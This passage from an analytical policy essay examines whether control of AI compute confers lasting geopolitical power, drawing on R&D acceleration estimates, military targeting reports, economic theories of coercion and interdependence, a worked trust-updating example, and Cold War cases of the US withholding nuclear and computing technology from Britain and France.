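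The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. If so, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that a rival could use without more chips.

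Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for total growth to double.

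Better methods in turn require both research labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling progress without more experimental compute would then take nine times as much research labour. Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

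These results partly support the view that a lead in compute gives lasting power, because automated researchers run on chips and a country with more chips can run more of them. But the acceleration happened without faster growth in training compute, so a rival with fewer chips might achieve something similar. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest view held by some economists, that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel out most of the gain from extra labour, but he thinks this shortage could still limit progress later.

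If AI progress depends closely on compute, the number of chips will matter more as research becomes automated. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives such a link, with the length of the tasks that AI can complete growing in proportion to compute. However, the model excludes the possibility that software could improve itself at an accelerating rate without more chips, which Davidson considers unresolved.

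The value of a lead in compute also depends on its timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a large lead next year could be worth more than the same lead in 2030, as Amodei assumes in his case for export controls.

### What AI has done for armed forces

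AI already helps armies choose targets faster. Späth cites press reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel's army went from choosing about 50 targets a year in Gaza to around 100 a day after it introduced the Gospel, an AI system.

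These figures measure how many targets an army can produce, not whether the targets were correct or whether hitting them achieved the war's aims. Officers who approve targets at this pace also have less time to catch mistakes.

The Iran campaign also needed little compute by the AI industry's standards. Maven used roughly 20 billion tokens on its busiest day, which Späth equates to the use of about 80,000 heavy civilian users. A middle power could probably handle that in a modest data centre of its own, but it would find it harder to get a model as good as Claude and connect it to satellites, drones and commanders. Ukraine's AI-guided drones need no data centre during an attack because they carry their computing on board, so they can follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

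So far, the military evidence is stronger for the value of good models and skilled use than for the value of a large national stock of chips. Cyber operations may be an exception. The strongest American models can exploit software flaws that Kimi K3 could not, and an attacker with more chips can run more copies of a model at once.

### Why wealth depends on adoption

A country gets richer from AI only if its businesses and public services use it well. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI help, and the least experienced gained most. The study covered only one company, so we can't infer from it how much a whole economy would gain.

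The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the sceptics their best historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computing, shift power towards the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, and that leading the most advanced industry matters less. Germany was ahead in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing and training the engineers to run it. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but the United States used computers more widely.

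China's policy resembles what Ding would recommend. The consultancy BCG reports that Beijing's "AI+" programme aims for AI-enabled devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. In May 2026 its top model cost $1.71 per million tokens, against $11.25 for the top American one. BCG also cites a projection that China would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026, although it has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Token counts are a poor measure of economic value, because small talk with a chatbot counts the same as an engineering calculation, but they suggest that scarce chips have not prevented wide use.

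AI differs from Ding's historical cases in two ways that make compute more important than those cases alone would suggest. A factory that bought an electric motor in 1910 could run it for decades without asking the manufacturer, whereas a business that rents AI uses compute every day, and its supplier can ration it. AI agents may also do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software to work with new systems. If they do, the gains could come in years instead of decades, and a temporary lead would matter more.

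Ding's argument still undermines any simple ranking of countries by their chips. If its hospitals and manufacturers use rented American compute well, Denmark could gain more than a country with larger but half-empty data centres. But relying on rented compute would expose Denmark to a cutoff.

### Whether those left behind can catch up

Washington has shown that it can withhold a closed model immediately. It has been less successful at withholding chips, since smugglers supply about a third of the compute in China. A government that does lack compute may be able to substitute better algorithms, which need less compute for the same result, or models that others have trained.

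*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, which would greatly shorten the time a follower needs to catch up to the leader's present capability. At the recent pace of compute growth, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute needs about 23 months to match the leader's present total, and a country with a twelfth needs about 32 months. If their algorithms also became three times more efficient each year, they could match the leader's present capability in about 11 and 15 months, respectively.

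The savings in compute can be much larger below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers over the period they studied, and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Späth compares the result to a rubber band because open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. He concludes that only the United States and China are in a race where being first is decisive, while other states can get AI that is good enough without training a frontier model.

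The sceptics' figures may make countries with few chips look better placed than they are, though. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models, measured the lost efficiency, and used earlier research to estimate the effect of other improvements. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain.

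Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models grow, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the design it replaced at a low level of performance, and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. A developer with little compute would therefore gain less from the same published idea than one with more.

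*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that restricting chips may also slow a rival's progress in software, because researchers need compute for their experiments. And the leader can use any published improvement on its own larger stock of chips.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a task needs a certain level of AI or better AI than a rival's. Summarising hospital records takes less compute each year, while network defenders have to keep up with attackers whose models also improve. A compute lead can therefore give lasting power in cyber conflict or AI research but very little in routine office work.

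### Oil, nuclear weapons and the dollar

When Jacob Helberg launched Pax Silica, he said that the 20th century ran on oil and steel and that the 21st "runs on compute". Others compare compute with nuclear weapons or with the dollar payment system. Four practical tests distinguish these comparisons. Chips and closed models have separate rows in the table because their results on the tests differ.

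| Source of power | Can a country store it? | Can others copy it? | How soon does denial hurt? | How long does replacement take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes, for months | No need, as other sellers' oil works too | Weeks to months, though prices rise sooner | Weeks from another seller, years from new fields |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for decades | The design more easily than the bomb material | At once, if an ally withdraws its protection | Years to decades |
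| Dollar payments | Partly, but others can freeze reserves held abroad | The software, but not the network of users | Days | Many years |
| AI chips | Yes, but they soon fall behind | With great difficulty | Months to years | Probably a decade or more for a full domestic industry |
| Closed AI models | No | Partly, through distillation | Hours | Days to weeks for a weaker model, perhaps a year or more for an equal one |

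Oil is a poor guide to chips because a country burns oil once but can use a chip for years. An oil embargo hurts sooner, but a buyer can turn to another producer. The relationship between companies and host governments also differs. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) points out that foreign oil companies needed the host country's oil, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. A government that seized a data centre would get the chips but no claim on the next model, whereas one that nationalised an oilfield got the oil.

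The comparison with nuclear weapons fits alliances quite well, since a few states have the weapons and others rely on them for protection. It is a poor guide to the value of a lead. France's roughly 290 warheads can deter Russia, which has thousands, because a small arsenal that survives an attack can still do unbearable damage. Nobody has identified an amount of compute that is enough regardless of how much a rival has. A large data centre also cannot be hidden the way a nuclear submarine can. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of how an adversary could directly reduce a country's AI power.

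The comparison with the dollar comes closest to explaining the June order. Ereli draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state that controls a hub, such as the dollar clearing system, can monitor what passes through it and cut users off. American cloud companies and model developers are hubs of this kind.

People use the dollar largely because others do, so building another payment system does not create a rival currency. A chip does the same calculation however many other people own one, although Nvidia gets a weaker advantage of this kind from its software. With enough money and time, a rich coalition could therefore escape dependence on American compute more easily than it could replace the dollar.

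American power over compute also needs much more upkeep than the dollar's position, which can last for decades without constant new investment. AI chips lose value quickly. Marciniak contrasts them with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which remained useful long after many of the companies that laid them had failed. The United States could cut off allies' access to AI as suddenly as it can impose financial sanctions, but its advantage in compute could disappear much sooner than the dollar's.

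### Whether states or companies hold the power

The American government is stronger than its AI companies in an open confrontation. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it within hours. In ordinary times, companies make most decisions, including what to charge and where to build. Marciniak warns that the same few firms can supply infrastructure, develop models, invest in other developers and compete with their own customers.

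Ereli notes that some observers call this a "technopolar" order, in which a few technology companies have the kind of influence great powers once had. That overstates the power of companies that a government can stop with a single letter, but governments do depend on them. Anthropic could refuse the military some uses of a model that helped plan strikes on Iran, and it decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. A foreign defence ministry trying to judge the balance of power in AI may therefore know less about it than the staff of one company.

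The history of oil suggests that this division of power can change. Yew and colleagues describe how American and European companies once held exclusive rights to oil-producing land in the Middle East, before the producing countries nationalised their oil. As a resource becomes more important, governments have more reason to take control of it, and Washington's use of export law in June was a step in that direction. Allied governments would find it harder to do the same, because the parent companies are American. Yew and colleagues also warn that firms selling "sovereign" clouds and models can define sovereignty to suit themselves.

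The American lead also depends on private money. BCG puts capital spending by the top American technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China, and expects the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Deals worth more than $1.5 trillion tie chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers together, so a failure at one could spread to the others.

Investment can fall suddenly. Capital spending by American telecoms companies dropped from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, according to figures cited by Marciniak. Today's largest investors in AI are more profitable than many of those companies were, but if they lost confidence in AI, the American lead in compute could stop growing without any action by Beijing.

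### Signs that would settle the question

Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power by its total compute and by the number of frontier models it can use, counted separately for the current generation, the last three and all generations. They borrow the idea from military aircraft, where a few advanced jets can beat many old ones. A second measure is the share of that power that comes from the country's own resources. These measures would help rank countries, but whether compute is becoming central to great-power politics also depends on how other governments behave.

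| What to observe | Compute is becoming a main axis | Compute is one valuable technology among many |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Governments make concessions on defence or trade to get it | Governments buy it on commercial terms |
| Alignment | Countries change coalitions when their access changes | Countries work with both Washington and Beijing at little cost |
| Catching up | Open models fall further behind and stay there | Open models keep catching up within months |
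| Results | Countries with more compute pull ahead in productivity or war | Countries with less compute but wide adoption do as well |
| Denial | A country remains much weaker years after losing access | It recovers with other suppliers or better algorithms |

The clearest sign so far that compute has become a bargaining tool in diplomacy came in May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. Ereli reports that the resulting agreements combined access to Nvidia chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Coalitions offer weaker evidence, because Kazakhstan could belong to both camps and the EU joined the American one without a guarantee of access.

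The gap between open and closed models is the easiest sign to track, since evaluators can test each new release within weeks. They would need to test difficult work, such as cyber defence, separately from everyday tasks. National productivity figures will take much longer to become informative, and most governments will have to choose their suppliers before then.

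## Why control of an input can weaken trust before it is used

A government that chooses a supplier of compute has to guess how the supplier's own government will behave for years to come. People call this guess trust, but the word covers two beliefs, that the partner means well and that it would lose too much by cutting supply, whatever it might want. An ally can hold either belief without the other. Mark Carney said after the June order that nobody had done anything wrong, but he still concluded that Canada needed to diversify. A company that buys parts from a rival, by contrast, may expect no goodwill but rely on the rival's wish to be paid.

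Both beliefs can weaken while the supply is still flowing, and scholars have been explaining why since 1945.

### Influence without a threat

In the classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that any state's ability to stop trading with another gives it influence over partners that would struggle without the trade. How much influence depends on what the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be to replace. Size matters too, because trade that makes up 2% of a large country's total might be half of a small neighbour's. The large country doesn't need to threaten anyone, because a minister who knows how much a break in trade would hurt will be careful not to offend it.

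*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) also credits Hirschman with an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. The index, in its usual modern form, sums the squares of the suppliers' shares. A ministry that splits its cloud spending equally among Amazon, Microsoft and Google scores 0.33 if each company counts as a separate supplier, which looks fairly diversified. If suppliers are grouped by the government that can give them orders, the ministry scores 1, the maximum, because all three are American.

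Hirschman mostly considered pairs of trading countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks, such as those that carry payments and internet traffic. New members tend to connect to members that already have many connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch others (the panopticon effect) or shut them out (the chokepoint effect).

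To use a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it do so, as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could monitor financial messaging and cut others off from it, as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could collect data from American companies even when allies objected, but it had no institution that could make those companies cut off other countries. American AI developers were in a similar position until June 2026. They had always been under US jurisdiction, but Howard Lutnick's letter showed that export law could make them stop serving foreigners. On this account, allies became more exposed when Washington found a usable legal tool, and they stayed exposed after the models came back.

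Ereli calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both effects. This description fits cloud services and closed models better than chips. A model developer receives its customers' requests, but Nvidia doesn't ordinarily see what a German hospital computes on chips the hospital owns.

Surveillance is in one way harder on trust than denial. Ten years without a cut-off is some evidence that a partner is restrained, but the same period without any sign of spying is much weaker evidence, because good spying leaves no sign. Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed the scale of American surveillance. The US government then issued a directive to reassure allies that it would not use their citizens' information in unduly invasive ways, but allies had no easy way to check whether it complied.

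### Fears of abandonment and entrapment

Military allies have long faced a similar problem. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes the fears of abandonment, in which a partner fails to help when it should, and entrapment, in which a partner drags its ally into a conflict the ally doesn't want. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that supporting an ally to keep it from leaving may encourage it to act more aggressively, while restraining it may lead it to doubt the relationship and leave.

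For compute, abandonment would mean being cut off, and entrapment would mean being pulled into the American contest with China, for example by having to copy export controls or stay out of Chinese initiatives, as the State Department's draft letter demanded in August. A Dutch government that matched every American chip control might make its access safer, but it would lose Chinese trade and risk Chinese retaliation. If it refused, it would keep its freedom but give Washington a reason to serve others first. Ereli similarly argues that states that align closely with Washington to get chips gain access but deepen the dependence that made access a problem.

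Snyder's notes also suggest why Washington might want to keep its promises vague. A weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, although a firm one gives it more leverage over an adversary. The European Union's failure to get even an informal guarantee of access fits this pattern, but it is not strong evidence that American officials were seeking leverage, because they may simply have wanted to avoid committing themselves before the next emergency. Under either explanation, the ally remains unsure what the United States will do.

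Whether such guessing breaks up an alliance depends partly on where else its members could go. Snyder argued that the dilemma is milder when there are only two great powers. During the Cold War, Europe depended directly on American protection, and the United States depended indirectly on Europe to help contain Soviet power. Neither side had much reason to fear that the other would leave, and Snyder thought this largely explained why conflict within NATO persisted. Frontier AI now looks much like his two-power world, so allies may complain loudly but stay. However, reducing dependence on American compute is easier than leaving a military alliance, because a government can do it gradually by buying some of its own machines or keeping an open-weight model ready.

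There is less evidence of entrapment than the theory might suggest. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which the United States fought a war because its commitment had emboldened an ally to behave aggressively. The United States had allied with states it thought might entrap it, but tried to limit the danger by attaching conditions. This should reassure Washington more than The Hague, since a small ally is in a poor position to impose conditions on a large one. The EU did set a condition on paper, by stating that its part in Pax Silica would not affect its own export controls.

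### Leaving before anyone is coerced

Clayton and colleagues model the problem formally. A dominant country, which they call the hegemon, sells a financial service that firms everywhere can use. The service works better as more firms use it. Every other country has a home alternative, which improves only as that country's firms use it.

First, each government taxes or subsidises its firms' use of the two services. The hegemon then threatens to cut off foreign firms' access unless they pay or make some other concession. Finally, the firms decide whether to comply, and production takes place.

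Let V be what a firm earns with access to the hegemon's service, V° what it would earn without it, and T the cost of the concession. The firm complies if

V − T ≥ V°.

The hegemon can therefore demand up to V − V°, the point at which the firm is no better off than if it had refused. So the hegemon gains from anything that makes its own service more attractive or the home alternative worse. The firm's government, however, wants to raise V°, because that is all its firms will get to keep.

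The government knows this before the hegemon makes any demand. Each firm that relies on the foreign service also reduces use of the home alternative, which makes that alternative less productive and lowers V°. In the simplest version of the model, the government's best policy is to keep its firms off the foreign service and subsidise the home one. All the other governments reason the same way, so the hegemon loses its power without carrying out a threat. Every country ends up worse off than it would be if no country could coerce another.

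Each country that leaves also makes the shared service less useful to those that remain, so they have less reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

They describe complete separation as an extreme outcome. In their more general model, governments only tend to move away from what the hegemon controls. The loop should be weaker for chips than for payments, since a data centre in Munich runs just as fast if Spain stops buying from Nvidia. It could be stronger for frontier models, whose developers need many customers to spread the cost of training.

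The most useful result for the American debate is that a hegemon can gain by limiting what it takes. If it can bind itself to take only a small enough fixed fraction of V, other countries will keep using its service, and both they and the hegemon will do better than they would with no limit. Suppose a shared service is worth 100 to a country and its own alternative is worth 70. An unrestrained hegemon could demand 30, which would leave the country with no reason to share. If the hegemon bound itself to take 10, the country would keep 90 and the hegemon would get 10 instead of nothing.

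Clayton and colleagues interpret some international institutions as rules that a dominant country accepts because they preserve its power. The rules do this only if the country's promise to follow them is credible. The researchers' model assumes that the hegemon can commit, but an American president can drop a predecessor's policy. The researchers suggest that something like this has happened, since both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier leaders.

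In the model, the hegemon's power also rises sharply as it approaches control of the whole supply. If its share falls from 95% to 85%, it still dominates, but the supply outside its control triples from 5% to 15%. For a medium-sized country, that could be enough to make refusal bearable. This is a good argument for modest alternatives over complete self-sufficiency, provided they are real substitutes.

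Governments may also have to worry about what their own companies would agree to. In a follow-up from June 2026, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare pressure on companies with pressure on governments. A company considers only what it would lose by complying, which may be much less than what the hegemon would gain. A German manufacturer might therefore hand over production data to keep its access to an AI model, even if the German government would have refused the same request.

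### A worked example

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, everyone knows that the hegemon will use whatever power it has, but real allies are unsure what kind of partner they have and change their minds as they watch it act. The following example uses invented numbers to show how that could work.

An ally gets 100 a year from shared American compute and would get 70 from its own. In any year with a cut-off, it loses 200. If p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, sharing is worth 100 − 200p on average. Sharing is therefore better if p is below (100 − 70)/200, or 15%.

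The ally thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner is coercive and would cut supply in 40% of years. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is restrained and would do so in only 5% of years, mostly in emergencies. The overall chance of a cut-off is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%.

Sharing is then worth 83 a year, and the ally stays.

Then a cut-off happens. A coercive partner is eight times as likely as a restrained one to cut off supply. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the ally raises its estimate of the chance that its partner is coercive to 0.04/0.085, or 47%. The expected chance of another cut-off in a given year rises to 21%. Sharing is now worth only 57, so the ally leaves, even though it still thinks its partner is more likely to be restrained than coercive.

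| Situation | Belief that the partner is coercive | Expected yearly chance of a cut-off | Chance at which the ally leaves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 8.5% | 15% | Stays |
| After one cut-off | 47% | 21% | 15% | Leaves |
| After one cut-off, with a guarantee that halves the loss | 47% | 21% | 30% | Stays |
| No cut-off, but the loss from one has doubled | 10% | 8.5% | 7.5% | Leaves |
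| No cut-off, but other disputes have raised suspicion | 30% | 15.5% | 15% | Leaves |

In the last two rows, the ally leaves even though its partner has never cut anything off. In the second-to-last row, its opinion of the partner hasn't changed either, but it relies on compute for more things, so an interruption would do more damage. Woodward and Rogoyski expect this to happen in cyber defence, where they think dependent states' exposure lies mostly in the future but grows as models improve. The ally would stay, however, if the advantage of sharing doubled along with the loss, because the threshold would remain at 15%.

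The guarantee in the third row works only by reducing the damage from a cut-off, not by improving the ally's opinion of its partner. Mutual dependence, which Anton Leicht and others recommend, would make the partner less willing to cut supply because it would fear retaliation. If that fear lowered a coercive partner's yearly chance of cutting supply from 40% to 14%, the ally would stay even if it were certain that its partner was coercive.

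Goodwill also recovers more slowly than it is lost. After the cut-off, two quiet years would bring the expected risk back below 15%, but suspicion would take five such years to fall back to 10% or less. By then an ally that had left would have paid for its own data centres and might see little reason to return.

No cabinet calculates like this, and the example leaves out the cost of switching. It also assumes the ally can switch at once, whereas a large data centre takes years to build. The ally therefore has reason to start hedging before the expected risk reaches the threshold. If it waits for proof of coercion, it will have no alternative ready.

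### Accidents, unspoken threats and the Pentagon

In 2008 a ship's anchor accidentally cut two undersea cables off the Egyptian coast and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. In the worked example, if an accident is equally likely with either kind of partner, the ally has no reason to change its suspicion from 10%. But the accident does as much harm as a deliberate cut-off. If the ally learned that accidents added ten percentage points to the yearly risk, the total would be 18.5% and the ally would leave, even though it believed in its partner's goodwill as much as before.

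AI supply could also fail for financial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most commercial frontier developers have levels of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. An ally that wants a backup may therefore be worried about a developer going bankrupt as well as about the US government cutting off access. Accidents can also feed suspicion by showing what a deliberate cut would do. Farrell and Newman report that repeated cable failures led to concern about sabotage.

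The June order lies somewhere between an accident and coercion, since a restrained government might also have issued it by overreacting to a security scare. If allies judge that a coercive government was only twice as likely as a restrained one to issue such an order, their suspicion would rise from 10% to 18%, the expected yearly risk would be about 11%, and the ally in the example would stay. It would leave only if it thought a coercive government was at least 3.6 times as likely to issue the order. Washington demanded nothing from its allies and withdrew the order within 18 days, which suggests a low ratio, but it let American organisations back in first, which suggests a somewhat higher one. Reasonable governments could disagree about the ratio, and therefore about whether to stay.

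The origin of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, suggests that control of an input can weaken trust before anyone makes a threat. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about what might happen if they came to depend on it, so a small group of them built SWIFT as a cooperative. Farrell and Newman mention no threat by First National City, so the prospect of its control seems to have been enough to make the other banks build an alternative.

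The banks had an easier choice than today's allies, though, because no system was dominant yet and they did not already depend on one. And by 2016 SWIFT itself served some 11,000 institutions and had become a hub that the United States and its allies could use against others. Similarly, if a group of middle powers built a shared cloud, its smaller members might eventually worry about whoever controlled it.

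The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the oddest of these cases because customer and supplier are in the same country. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

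European officials could make the same argument more strongly. The Pentagon can take its American supplier to an American court, and the US government can stop that company's exports with a letter. A German ministry has neither advantage, and it has to consider the US government's intentions as well as the supplier's. If a supplier's ability to influence a model is a security risk for the Pentagon, it would seem to be one for the ministry too. Washington has therefore weakened its claim that allies worry too much about American control.

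The case does not clearly show that control alone destroys trust, because Anthropic had already named uses it would not support. The Pentagon was reacting to that stated position as well as to a capability. The government's motive is also in dispute. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But even if the designation in this case was partly a punishment, two judges found the argument about control sufficient to uphold it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

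### Whether compute caused the distrust

The European Council on Foreign Relations poll, in which 16% of Europeans considered the United States a reliable ally, is limited evidence about compute. The German Marshall Fund article that cites the poll gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. The answer also combines the two kinds of trust, since someone might call the United States unreliable because it seems hostile or because its policies change every few weeks. A question about alliances in general also does not show what people think about depending on American technology.

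Leppo's survey of South Koreans, in a University of Georgia dissertation, comes closer to testing how distrust might spread. Leppo examined how a partner's reliability affects attitudes towards an alliance. Unreliable partners reduced people's trust in the agreement and made them want less military integration. If people react the same way to shared technology, doubts about a partner's general conduct would make them less willing to depend on its compute. But Leppo surveyed ordinary citizens about military ties, and ministers choosing a cloud provider also consider other factors, such as price.

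The timing suggests that compute did not start the distrust. In 2024 Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness found that the EU depended on other countries for 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The German Marshall Fund dates the surge in the sovereignty debate to after that report, and thinks that distrust of Washington over tariffs and Greenland spread to American technology firms. Europeans had lived with heavy dependence for years with much less alarm, so dependence alone does not seem enough to cause distrust.

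The causes are hard to separate completely because technology was part of the other disputes. The Trump administration used tariffs and trade investigations, or the threat of them, to press the EU to change its digital rules. American sanctions cut judges of the International Criminal Court off from email and credit cards. AI was also becoming more useful during the same months, which would have made a cut-off more damaging whatever Washington did.

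Judging by the worked example, the causes seem to multiply one another. An ally that had no quarrel with Washington might put the chance that its partner is coercive at only 2%. One cut-off would raise that to 14% and the expected yearly risk to about 10%, so the ally would stay. The ally that started at 10% would leave after the same event. If tariffs and Greenland had already moved European governments from the first ally's estimate towards the second's, the June order would have done much more damage than it would have on its own. The order would also have mattered little to a country that didn't use American models, however much it disliked the tariffs.

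On present evidence, the broader disputes probably created most of the distrust, while control over compute made that distrust riskier to ignore. The German Marshall Fund's account is one organisation's reading, and it is about Europe. Singapore had no dispute like the one over Greenland, and its concern in November about access came directly from a chip rule.

Later events could show which explanation is more likely. If Washington settled its disputes over tariffs and Greenland, and allies then went back to buying American services as before, their distrust over compute would have come mostly from those disputes. If they instead kept moving hospitals and armed forces onto systems that Washington could not switch off, American control over compute would be the more likely cause of the distrust.

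## What allies did when a partner withheld technology

Since 1945, Washington has at times withheld technology from its allies, although it was seldom trying to force a concession from them. The allies' responses varied. Some built a replacement (exit), some paid for alternatives while still buying American technology (hedging), and many disputes ended with access restored (repair). This record supports the common worry that Washington uses such power on its friends, which is often raised about American control of compute, but it gives weaker support to the accompanying claim that the friends then build their own.

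### Britain's bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and an agreement at Quebec in August 1943 provided for close consultation between the United States, Britain and Canada. Three years later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Congress wanted to keep the bomb secret, not to single out Britain, and few of its members knew what President Roosevelt had promised Churchill.

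In January 1947, while bread was still rationed, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb anyway. They had an unusual advantage because scientists who had worked at Los Alamos came home knowing much of what was needed. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) dates Britain's first atomic test to October 1952 and its first thermonuclear test to May 1957.

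Britain and the United States grew closer as allies while the United States withheld nuclear weapons technology. American bombers returned to British bases in 1948, and both countries helped to found NATO in 1949. In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, Congress allowed the exchange of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, so it regained access partly by showing that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help. It then gave up much of that independence. It cancelled its own long-range missile in 1960, later bought American Polaris missiles, and now draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy.

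The United States also stopped exchanging information with Britain on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in the 1960s. A document published by the National Security Archive (2022) records that it did so by declaring its new work to be production technology, which their agreement did not cover. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. All three already had centrifuge programmes, so the American decision was at most part of the reason. Their company, Urenco, has been about as successful as any allied alternative, and now enriches uranium in New Mexico for American power stations.

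### The computers that France could not buy

France had less help to lose. After the war the United States took all the uranium from the Congolese mines that had supplied French scientists, and American intelligence thought France had no large deposits of its own. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes how the new Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) trained prospectors, gave them Geiger counters and sent them across the granite of central France in lines 25 metres apart. They confirmed an important vein near Limoges in November 1948. By 1955 the CEA could call France the largest uranium producer in Western Europe.

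In August 1963 President Kennedy made all American help to France depend on French nuclear policy and on France's integration into NATO. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* set out a policy of opposing new national nuclear forces that were not assigned to NATO, and it named France. That year the American company Control Data announced its 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted one. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) reports that Washington refused the export licence in May 1965.

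At about this time, Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered two French requests, one for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 agreement and one for two computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, he urged quick approval of the uranium request because the French would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. No agreement between governments covered the computers, so he saw "no comparable political aspect" and made no recommendation. The 1959 agreement therefore gave France a stronger claim to bomb-grade material than it had to commercial computers.

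The United States soon relaxed its refusal. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed on a compromise that let the CEA's civil side, but not its weapons division, buy the largest American computers. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM machine in 1968. Because both divisions belonged to the same agency, Washington presumably had to rely on French assurances about who was using the machines. The American rule of November 2026 on chips for data centres also depends on who the user is.

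France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test, while Britain had needed less than five years. Billaud, who ran the weapons design centre at Limeil until 1966, blames French officials for the delay rather than the computer ban. For years the defence ministry refused to fund thermonuclear research, and his team already had a powerful American computer, an IBM Stretch. In June 1965, a month after the licence refusal, the head of the fusion branch asked for all the available computing power to write a new program. Billaud thought the difficulty was conceptual and removed him. The team then used the Stretch to work out how dense the fuel had to be, and later got a useful tip from a foreign source.

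Billaud has a stake in this account because he sided against the man who wanted more computing, but it fits the dates. The ban may have delayed the French, but it did not stop them, because a second-best American computer they already had was good enough.

### What the Plan Calcul built

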